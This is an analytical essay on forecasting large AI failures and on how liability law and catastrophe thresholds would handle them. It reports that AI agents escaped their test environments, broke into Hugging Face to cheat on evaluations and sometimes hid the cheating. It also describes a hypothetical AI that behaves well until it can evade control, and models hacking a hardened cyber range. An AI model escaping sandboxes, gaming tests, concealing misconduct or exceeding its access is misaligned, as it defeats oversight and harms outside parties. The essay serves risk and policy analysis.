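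This is a good reason not to treat the break-in as a forecast of what products on sale will do, but it is less reassuring about AI development as a whole. Real work also includes tasks that nobody can complete as specified, and the spreadsheet task in May had nothing to do with hacking. According to The Decoder, METR says that Anthropic has reported incidents similar to the break-in, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

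METR's findings also have limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand transcripts to review, most of them extremely long. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that this model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The counts of motives came from one of these AI reviews, which the investigators did not have time to check closely.

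The agreed scope also left out whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which is the most important question for anyone drawing conclusions about a catastrophe from this case. Experiments on the main model might help answer it, but OpenAI has deactivated the model, and even its own researchers can no longer use it.

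## Why the present record may mislead in either direction

Every recorded incident involved AI systems with the access and safeguards they had at the time. The record could therefore understate future harm, because newer systems may be able to do harm that no earlier one could, or overstate it, because developers fix faults and institutions learn to cope with them.

### A jump between model generations

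The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and checks whether a model can break into them without human help. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on one of these networks, which was small and weakly defended. The attack took 32 steps, and the model completed it in three of ten attempts.

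The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 completed runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in all 11. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, although Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that more time or different prompting might have helped it. The institute's chief executive wrote that staff had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer" (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

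The models started on a machine with access to the network but no login details. Their goal was to obtain the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the company's research systems. Unlike earlier test networks, this one had no deliberate weakness, so the models had to find their own way in. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier networks. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra's.

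Several test conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off the safeguards against hacking that OpenAI applies to its public products. Automated security software ran on the network, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and a configuration error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. But the models had no internet access, and the institute thinks a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved their results.

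Such tests can make progress look more sudden than it is because they count an attack as a success only if every essential step succeeds. A model that completes each of 32 steps 90% of the time, without retries, will finish about 3% of its attacks. At 99% per step, it will finish about 72%. Tests on smaller tasks show a large but less abrupt improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges in a set based on real software and hardware, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hard challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category.

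Incident databases resemble the all-or-nothing test because they mostly record completed harms. They could show very little while models were becoming reliable at each step of a serious attack. Failing a hard test also does not prove that a model is safe. GPT-5.6 Sol failed one, yet it was one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

### Systems that behave well until misbehaviour pays

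In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines an AI system that is running a clinical trial and cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly. It manipulates people into taking part, some suffer terrible side effects, and the drug company finds out and shuts the system down or reprogrammes it. A system that better understood its situation might instead serve the company faithfully and keep a spotless record until it had a chance to escape human control.

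Suppose an AI system breaks rules only when it has at least a 90% chance of getting away with it. As its skill improves and that chance rises from 5% to 60%, it will continue to behave well, but at 95% it will misbehave. Someone tracking its misconduct over this period would see none and then a sudden change, which they could not have predicted by extending the earlier trend.

The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence against this possibility, because successful concealment leaves no record. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did try to hide their cheating, but only to pass a test, and they wrote out their reasoning where investigators could read it.

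Skill at concealment probably develops gradually, so clumsy deceptions should come before successful ones and give developers some warning. This is the best reason to doubt that the first visible case would be a catastrophe. But developers who train a model not to deceive them can penalise only the deceptions they detect, and may end up with a model that deceives them more carefully. A fall in detected deception could therefore mean that models had become either more honest or harder to catch.

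Forecasters also disagree about how much weight to put on current good behaviour. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI soon becomes superintelligent, debated the researcher Ege Erdil in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, says an important crux of their disagreement is how relevant it is that today's AI systems mostly "seem to be pretty nice".

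### Dangers that may have no small version

Some harms, such as outbreaks of infectious disease, are either very small or enormous. If each infected person infects R others on average, and R is below 1, one initial case leads to about 1/(1 − R) cases in total, which is two if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing. If R is 2 and there is no vaccine or change in behaviour, a disease that took hold would eventually infect about 80% of the population.

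A pathogen designed with the help of AI might infect a handful of people and die out without anyone connecting it with AI. A slightly more transmissible version might cause a pandemic. The record might then contain no medium-sized disaster to extrapolate from.

Warnings could still appear before anyone fell ill, such as a request for help that a chatbot refused or an arrest before an attack. These are more likely to be in company logs and police files than in incident databases. Direct testing of models is another source of evidence. By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had examined more than 30 advanced systems over two years, and its research covered chemistry and biology as well as hacking. Such tests can show that a model would be useful to an attacker, but not how many people want to carry out an attack or could manage the laboratory work.

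### Reasons the record may overstate future harm

The present record may overstate future harms because developers fix problems. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026) describes the changes to research infrastructure, testing and monitoring that OpenAI announced after the break-in. If those changes work, a forecast that assumes the same failure will keep happening at the same rate will be too high. However, critics quoted by Fortune asked why OpenAI had not stopped the test and paused training when it first discovered that its agents had made a message board. OpenAI had also closed some security gaps only days before the main attack. Closing one route out of a test environment does little to reduce an agent's tendency to look for another.

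Institutions can also adapt. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by urging organisations to reassess their defences. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes trials of advanced models in the government's own cyber defence, where the skills that make a model a good attacker can help it find weaknesses before criminals do. Institutions may have little time to adapt. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, models that anyone can download trailed the best models by six to ten months in hacking ability, and the gap later narrowed. Once a criminal downloads a model, its developer can no longer monitor or withdraw it.

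Companies may also be slower to release a system when the stakes are high. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, it can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating. According to Thesis9, the company then launched the model with tighter safeguards and offered a more permissive version only to approved security users. This limited who could use the most dangerous abilities, but OpenAI still released the model to the public.

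Finally, a real attack requires more than a model that succeeds in the laboratory. Suppose a model always succeeds there, but an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past its safeguards, defenders miss 20% of intrusions, and half of those they miss cause serious damage. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of causing serious damage, which is much less alarming than 12 successes out of 12. But at $168 each, 100 attempts would cost only $16,800, and if the attempts were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one caused serious damage.

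### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that is bound to become superintelligent.

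*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that a long causal chain connects an improvement in a model to its effect on society. Someone must build a product around the model, users must learn to use it, and organisations and laws must change. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. The paper gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century even though the problems caused by failing to modernise have become obvious.

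Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power should lie outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They think people can control AI without first solving how to give it the right goals, and that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Because they expect the social effects of AI to be unpredictable, they favour resilience, the ability to respond to harms nobody foresaw, over attempts to prevent every harm. They accept that some harms, such as the delusions some chatbot users develop, have already surprised observers, while AI manipulation of elections, which many people had predicted was imminent, had not materialised when they wrote.

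Narayanan and Kapoor also give an example of the difference between predicting technology and predicting its effects. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast of AI up to 2026. They call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but Kokotajlo has conceded that its predictions about society got even the direction of change wrong. This supports their view that knowing what a model can do is a poor guide to the harm that follows.

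The Zero Energy result does not refute any of this. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in advance that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. Their position is consistent, but it means only evidence about control and actual harm can test their view.

The Hugging Face break-in is such evidence. It happened during testing, which counts against their claim that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". One could reply that a company in effect deploys an agent by giving it tools, a network and days of running time. But if that counts as deployment, slow adoption elsewhere offers much less protection, because AI companies use their own newest systems long before hospitals or air traffic controllers do.

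The evidence on controlling AI agents is mixed. On 28 July, monitoring at the AI Security Institute detected data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent under test had open internet access and no filters against hacking. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended. External controls can work, but a leading developer failed to use them despite having every reason to. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about what is technically possible but too optimistic about what companies will do.

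In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discussed these events in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They acknowledge a wider set of cases, including one in which OpenAI agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious software. They present their position as a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers. Many of the safety researchers see the incidents mainly as a crisis of alignment and expect agents to learn to reason covertly. The known damage has stayed limited, as the normal-technology view would predict, but only a few months have passed.

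### What each side should expect next

Predictions about capability will not settle this dispute. Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil at around 20%, yet they agree that society needs a serious plan in either case. Future incidents could provide better evidence of which view is right. The expectations below are inferences from each side's arguments.

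| | If sudden, dangerous jumps are likely | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| After a large gain in capability | Much larger losses within months | Losses grow slowly, as organisations adopt the new systems |
| After a developer fixes a failure | The same cause produces a different failure | Similar failures become rarer, and staff catch them sooner |
| Where the worst incidents happen | Often inside AI companies, before release | Mostly in products, and where defences are poor |
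| How systems act when unobserved | Sometimes much worse than in tests | Much as they do in tests |

Fraud offers another test, since it already makes up a large part of the incident record. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. That prediction would look wrong if AI scammers succeeded far more often than skilled human scammers with the same information and number of attempts.

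A quiet year is harder to interpret. It could mean that the danger is low, or that the dangerous failures give no warning.

### How much a near miss should change a reader's mind

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is either high, at 2% a year, or low, at 0.2% a year, and a reader starts out 20% confident that it is high. How far a year's near misses should change that depends on which of two hypotheses is true:

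- **Warned:** There are 100 near misses for every catastrophe. The expected number is therefore two a year if the danger is high and 0.2 a year if it is low.
- **Silent:** Catastrophes come without near misses. Any near misses have unrelated causes, and the expected number is 0.2 a year whether the danger is high or low.

If near misses occur independently, the chance of seeing none in a year is e^(−m), where m is the expected number. Under the warned hypothesis, this is 13.5% if the danger is high and 81.9% if it is low. Bayes' rule tells the reader to multiply the starting odds by the ratio of those two chances:

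new odds = (0.20 / 0.80) × (0.135 / 0.819) = 0.041

Odds of 0.041 correspond to a probability of about 4%. The chance of exactly three near misses is 18% if the danger is high and 0.11% if it is low, so observing exactly three multiplies the odds that the danger is high by about 165.

| The reader believes | Before | After a year with none | After a year with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warned hypothesis | 20% | 4% | 98% |
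| The silent hypothesis | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Each is equally likely | 20% | 13% | 95% |

(The absence of a catastrophe during the year hardly changes these figures, for the same reason that the 3/n bound is so weak over short periods.)

Three near misses in a year should change an undecided reader's view much more than a year with none. Three are likely only if the danger is high and gives warning, so they are evidence for both. A year with none is fairly likely under most of the possibilities, including the one where the danger is high but gives no warning.

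These results depend heavily on the assumed numbers. In discussing punitive damages, Weil considers cases with 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe and cases with only 10. With 10, a reader who accepts the warned hypothesis would lower their confidence only from 20% to 17% after one quiet year, and to 4% after ten.

The definition of a near miss matters just as much. Suppose unrelated causes produce two near misses a year under the silent hypothesis, rather than 0.2. Three in a year would then raise the undecided reader's confidence to 33% instead of 95%. Anyone who counts the Hugging Face break-in and the other escapes of 2026 as near misses therefore needs to know how often such escapes would happen even if the danger of catastrophe were low, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

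## The kinds of large-scale failure that liability would have to cover

Nobody yet knows how likely a very large AI failure is, but lawmakers can work out in advance which large failures victims could successfully sue over. Two failures that each cost $2 billion may have completely different results in court, depending on who acted, how many people were hurt, whether anyone can trace the harm to its cause, whether the law compensates that kind of loss, and whether anyone could pay the damages.

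### Which losses the law compensates

American courts readily award damages for death, physical injury and property damage. They also compensate the financial losses that result, such as the wages a driver loses while recovering from a crash. They are much more reluctant to award damages when the claimant has lost only money. In 2015 and 2016 a gas storage site near Los Angeles leaked for about four months, thousands of residents moved out, and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that businesses with no injuries or property damage could not recover their lost income in a negligence suit.

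One reason for this restriction is that liability would otherwise have no obvious limit. If the shops could sue, so could their suppliers, and then the suppliers' employees. Courts make exceptions for fraud and for careless statements within certain relationships, which is how Moffatt won a claim against Air Canada. Outside these exceptions, a business usually needs a contract or insurance to protect it from financial loss. Courts also disagree about whether deleted or corrupted data counts as damaged property, which will matter for AI agents that work mainly with files.

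The law also restricts claims for emotional harm. Someone who sues over carelessness that caused only distress usually has to show something more, such as that they were in physical danger or saw a close relative get hurt, though the details vary by state. A family can sue over a suicide that a chatbot allegedly encouraged, but a user who spent months in a frightening delusion and then recovered would have a harder case.

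Discrimination mostly has its own statutes because traditional tort law did little about it. Judges generally left private employers and landlords free to choose whom they dealt with, and a rejected applicant loses income but suffers no injury or property damage. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and later laws created claims that can be easier to prove than negligence, since a hiring rule that disproportionately excludes one group can be illegal even if nobody intended that, unless the employer can justify it. But the 1964 act's employment provisions now limit damages other than back pay to $300,000 per claimant, even against the largest employers. They also apply only to certain kinds of defendant, such as employers and employment agencies, which is why Workday's argument that it just supplies software matters so much.

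### Five kinds of large failure

Mass harm by a person who misuses a model is the simplest of the five for a court. Suppose a man with no scientific training uses a chatbot to prepare a poison gas attack on a railway station, and 60 people die. He is clearly liable but has no money, so the families sue the developer. The developer replies that the man's crime caused the deaths. This defence can fail, because a court may hold a company liable for someone else's crime if the crime was foreseeable and the company carelessly failed to guard against it.

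The families would still have to prove that the chatbot made a difference, which is hard if the man could have found the same instructions with a search engine. If he ran a downloaded model on his own computer, there may be no record of the conversation. At $10 million a death, damages would come to $600 million, which the largest developers could pay and many smaller ones could not.

In other cases an agent does something harmful that no one told it to do. Imagine that a warehouse company asks an agent to cut its electricity bill. The agent finds login details for the grid operator's systems and changes some settings, which blacks out a city for three days. Twelve people die, the failure burns out $80 million of equipment, and businesses lose $3 billion in sales.

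The victims cannot sue the agent, which is not a legal person and owns nothing. They need to show that a company was careless, which could be the developer that trained the agent, the warehouse company that gave it too much freedom, or the grid operator that left its login details exposed. Each can blame the others. Tracing the cause may be easier than in the station attack, because agents often write out their reasoning, as those that attacked Hugging Face did. The type of loss is a harder problem, because courts would compensate victims for the deaths and the ruined equipment, but probably not for most of the lost sales, which make up about 97% of the financial damage.

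A third kind is a correlated failure, in which one flaw affects many deployers at once. Suppose a developer updates its model, and accounting tools that use it at 3,000 companies begin to pay suppliers' invoices into the wrong accounts. Each company loses $800,000 before anyone notices, for a total of $2.4 billion. The cause is easy to trace because all the tools fail on the same day, and the developer may well have enough money to cover the losses. But the losses are purely financial, so courts would generally look to the contracts. If each contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees, and those fees are $50,000, the companies can recover at most $150 million, about 6% of what they lost.

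The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability for AI developers, objects that developers use such contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that can do little to test or fix the model. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but a small firm usually has to accept the standard ones. *Algorithmic Black Swans*, by the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024), gives an example of a shared flaw. In 2017, attackers used a single vulnerability in widely used software to compromise the financial records of 143 million consumers.

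Accumulating harm, such as the false debts in Robodebt, raises different problems because each loss is too small to justify its own lawsuit. Suppose a free chatbot gives slightly wrong tax advice for five years, and 4 million users each miss a $300 credit. Together they lose $1.2 billion, but most never find out. A class action, in which many people sue together, might help those who do. But the developer would probably argue that the court must decide separately whether each user relied on the advice, and that argument often defeats class actions. Ability to pay is less of an obstacle here, since a large company could compensate these users over several years.

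Finally, some harms would be so great that no working courts or no claimants remained. Kolt imagines attackers exploiting a weakness in AI systems that control aviation to carry out an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 or worse, which sets off a devastating war. Kolt argues that no sum of money could compensate for this. If the war also destroyed the government, there would be no court to sue in, and in the worst case nobody would be left to bring a claim.

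The prospect of damages gives a company no reason to avoid a disaster that would leave no court to award them. A 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a $100 trillion loss has an expected cost of $10 billion a year, but the risk of such a disaster adds nothing to what the company expects to pay in damages. Some other rule would have to apply before the harm happened.

### Rules built on today's cases

Kolt argues that lawmakers who concentrate on immediate AI harms write rules that miss the largest ones. The article reviews American, European and Canadian proposals from the early 2020s. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights phrased each of its five principles in the second person, such as "you should be protected from abusive data practices". Canada's draft law counted only harm to individuals' health, property or finances. Kolt thinks the EU's AI Act had a similar focus because it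 grew out of product safety law.

These definitions would cover a misled traveller or a rejected job applicant. They fit badly with harm to an election or to public trust, which has no particular victim. Kolt also thinks the proposals neglected malicious use, and cites a case in which a model for finding drugs was adapted to design 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours. (Designing a molecule is far from making a weapon, but the example does show how easily the purpose of a model can change.)

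Kolt uses AI coding tools to explain why developers may pay for only a fraction of the harm they cause. If a tool writes code with a security hole, the people who suffer most are the customers who use the finished software, and they have never dealt with the tool's developer. The programmer who used the tool, rather than its developer, may be liable for not checking the code. Each customer may lose too little to sue, while their combined losses may be more than any one company or insurer could cover. A developer in this position has little financial reason to make the tool safer.

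A liability system modelled on today's court cases would have similar gaps. Moffatt knew whose chatbot had given the wrong answer, could show the tribunal what it had written, and claimed a sum that any airline could afford. Rules based on these conditions would work poorly for the station attack, where the main wrongdoer has no money, and would do nothing about the war.

Some of Kolt's criticisms are now out of date. For example, the draft EU act did not require developers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but the final act does for the models that pose the greatest risks. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the scope of this duty is still legally uncertain. In the United States, the newest state laws on advanced AI have the opposite problem, because they focus almost entirely on catastrophe.

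### Rules built for catastrophe

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, makes developers of the most advanced models assess and report "catastrophic risk". The definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

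- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The numbers changed as the bill moved through the legislature. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version that set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured.

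New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act originally aimed to prevent "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). An amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the original article and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and enforcement will begin on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

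Anthropic used the same numbers in a draft federal bill that Politico published in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The risk would also have to be imminent, a much stricter test than California's. A model with a 5% chance of enabling a mass killing within the next three years surely poses a material risk, but a court might well not call it imminent.

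| | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | What the definition is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Safety plans and incident reports |
| New York's original act | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Safety duties for developers |
| New York's act as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Safety plans and incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Court orders to block a model |

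California's definition depends on how a disaster happens as well as how large it is. If a faulty update caused dosing software at hundreds of hospitals to give patients too much of a drug, and 200 of them died, this would probably fall outside the definition. The model would not have helped with a weapon or escaped anyone's control, and an honest mistake is not murder or assault. The misdirected invoices seem to fall outside it for the same reason. A $2 billion cyberattack also seems to fall outside it if a human criminal directs the model at each stage, because the law covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

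The blackout is a closer case. The agent carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, but the 12 deaths and $80 million of ruined equipment are both well below the thresholds, so the outcome would depend on whether the $3 billion in lost sales counts as a loss of property. California's definition of property includes intangible property, so a lawyer could argue that it does. New York explicitly excludes falls in the value of shares, so if trading agents there caused a stock market crash that wiped out $500 billion, none of that loss would count.

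### Slow harms and the case for a high threshold

The wrong tax advice would not meet California's test, because it arises from millions of separate conversations and involves none of the three kinds of conduct. Critics see this as a serious gap. *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, objects that Anthropic's draft leaves out job losses, deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination. It adds that no publicly disclosed AI safety incident has reached the draft's threshold.

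Huxiu's second criticism is weaker than it looks, because the thresholds cover harm that a model might cause. An incident that injures nobody could still reveal a risk large enough to qualify. A rule meant to prevent disasters should also apply before one happens. The omission of slow harms is harder to justify, because they can cause more than a billion dollars in damage without any single event that a regulator could investigate.

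Supporters of high thresholds reply that the thresholds keep the duties narrow. SB 53's findings state that the law should alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A California Legislature analysis called the bill "light-touch" and narrower than its predecessor. If the same duties covered every biased decision or false answer, they would apply to many ordinary businesses, and a regulator might struggle to find the few reports of serious danger among thousands of routine ones.

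A narrow safety law need not weaken anyone's other rights. New York's amended act does not let victims sue for violations, but it expressly preserves their rights and remedies under existing law. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft would leave civil-rights and child-safety laws alone. Preserving existing law works well for discrimination, which already has its own statutes, but less well for the tax advice or the misdirected invoices, where existing law would give the victims little.

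*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that American bills all set high thresholds for deaths or economic damage, while the EU's broader approach also includes infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm. A smaller change than adopting the EU's approach would be to let regulators combine incidents with the same cause, which would help with repeated harms from one model without extending the duties to small companies.

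### What a threshold can be used for

SB 53 and the New York act mainly require companies to publish plans and report incidents. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but these fines are trivial next to a billion-dollar loss. They punish failures such as not reporting an incident, and victims would have to seek compensation through an ordinary lawsuit.

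Anthropic's draft bill concerns the power to suspend a model, but it could also affect lawsuits by limiting the injunctions courts can issue. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the draft would stop state legislatures or courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. The Commerce Department would instead have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and the court would consider how the order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

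Hashim also thinks the draft improves on a rival bill in some ways, including its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company would revise the wording on state law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the draft "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law".

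A similar threshold can even protect developers from liability. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill under which developers of advanced models would not be liable for causing the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Under a rule like that, the families of 99 people killed in an attack could sue the developer, but a 100th death could give the developer a defence against all the families.

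## How courts use earlier incidents to decide fault

Where no statute shields a developer, the victims of a large AI failure will usually have to prove negligence, and earlier, smaller failures may be their best evidence. They have to show that a reasonable company would have expected that kind of harm and done more to prevent it, but they do not have to show that the earlier failures predicted the size of the later one.

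### From an earlier incident to a finding of negligence

Suppose a developer's agent escapes from its test environment onto the internet in March and does no damage. In June another agent gets out by the same route, takes control of a factory machine and wrecks it. The factory's owner sues.

The March escape gave the developer notice of the danger. If an engineer reported it, the company knew about it. If it appeared only in logs that nobody read, the owner can argue that a reasonable company would have read them. The escape also makes this type of harm foreseeable, because the developer can no longer say that nothing had ever escaped its test environment.

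The escape also raises the level of care that counts as reasonable. American judges often explain this with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that inspecting the test environment costs $5,000 per test and a damaging escape would cost $10 million. If the developer could reasonably have put the chance of such an escape at 1 in 100,000 before March, the expected harm was $100 per test, and skipping the inspection was reasonable. If the March escape should have raised that estimate to 1 in 1,000, the expected harm became $10,000, and skipping the inspection was negligent. Jurors seldom do this sum. California's standard instructions simply ask them what a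 reasonably careful person would have done.

The owner must still show that an inspection would have prevented the damage. This can be hard to prove, but courts are often lenient about the proof when the carelessness is clear. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 ruling by Judge Guido Calabresi, under which a jury may conclude that an act caused an accident if the act was wrongful because it made that type of accident more likely.

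### Which incidents count

Judges generally admit evidence of an earlier incident only if it was substantially similar to the one in dispute. The match must be close if a claimant is using the incident to prove that a product is dangerous, but a looser match is usually enough to prove notice, as long as the incident should have alerted the company to the danger. Similarity depends more on how the incident happened than on how much damage it did, so a near miss can be better evidence than a serious accident with a different cause. American evidence rules also stop a claimant from using past misconduct merely to suggest that a company tends to be careless.

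In 1985, in a case about a doctor shot in a hospital car park, California's Supreme Court refused to make an earlier similar crime a condition of liability, partly because the first victim would then always lose. The court partly retreated in 1993, when it held that a shopping centre did not have to hire security guards, an expensive precaution, unless violent crime was highly foreseeable. It said claimants could rarely prove this without similar crimes in the past.

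A court applying this reasoning to AI might require a developer to take cheap precautions, such as reading its logs, based on general warnings alone, but might require it to halt an expensive series of tests only after something had gone wrong.

### The type of harm and its extent

Courts usually require the type of harm to be foreseeable, but not its full extent. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship leaked oil into Sydney Harbour, welding set the oil alight, and the fire destroyed a wharf. On appeal from Australia, the Privy Council in London held that the ship's operators did not have to pay for the fire, because a reasonable person would have expected the oil to foul the wharf but not to burn on water. In a later case, the owners of ships damaged in the same fire presented different evidence, and the Privy Council found that the fire was foreseeable.

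In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while two boys were playing there, and the explosion badly burned one of them. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. An American court reached a similar result in the *Kinsman* case (1964), after a badly moored ship broke loose in Buffalo, hit another ship and helped block a river. Those responsible had to pay for the flooding that followed, although it was far worse than anyone would have predicted.

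The size of a possible loss affects how much care a company should have taken, because it is the L in Hand's formula. But once a court has found the company negligent, the company owes damages for all of a foreseeable type of loss, even if nobody expected the loss to be so large, so an earlier incident that cost $50,000 could help make a developer liable for $5 billion.

No court has yet applied these rules to the combinations below, so the answers are inferences from the older cases.

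| Earlier record | Later harm | Does the record make the harm foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring recommendations | The same bias at a thousand employers | Yes, because only the extent differs |
| Biased hiring recommendations | A cyberattack by an agent | Almost certainly not |
| Agents leaving their test environments | A cyberattack by an agent on an outside company | Probably |
| Cyberattacks by agents on outside companies | Deaths after an agent disables a hospital's computers | Arguable |

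A claimant who argued that biased outputs made a cyberattack foreseeable would have to describe both as "AI doing what its developer did not intend". If courts accepted a description that broad, nearly every AI failure would be foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement would mean nothing. The claimant could cite the experiments on emergent misalignment, but they don't show that an ordinary biased model is likely to carry out a cyberattack.

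Escapes from test environments are much better evidence, particularly if the agents were being tested on their hacking ability. Ramakrishnan compares AI agents with employees. In a 2023 case against the investment bank PJT Partners, New York's highest court let a fraud victim pursue a negligent supervision claim because the bank allegedly knew or should have known from an employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan argues that there is a stronger case for holding a developer responsible, because it made the agent rather than just hiring it.

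The hospital deaths would probably cause the most argument. A developer could say that earlier agents had only copied data, so physical injury was a different type of harm. The families could reply that everyone knows hospitals depend on computers. Judges have sometimes defined the type of harm narrowly, as the developer would. In 1964 an English court denied damages to a worker burned when a cover fell into a vat of molten chemicals, because the chemical eruption that burned him was unforeseeable, even though a splash was foreseeable.

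### California's suit against OpenAI

California is asking a court to decide what OpenAI should have foreseen before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of that month. On 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and a linked company, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court.

Bonta's suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, rather than on negligence. It also asks the court to end a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Hugging Face itself might struggle to sue for negligence. Ramakrishnan writes that existing tort law offers no remedy when a model repeatedly gets into someone's database and does no tangible damage, but leaves the victim with a large bill for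 investigation and protection.

Foreseeability is central to California's case against OpenAI. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, broke its own internal policies, and in the weeks before the attack ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its tests as secure and closely monitored.

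The best evidence that OpenAI had notice may be the security alert of 27 June, which came during the same hacking test. OpenAI can answer that before it resumed testing, it closed the gaps it had found. The dispute would then be about whether those fixes were enough.

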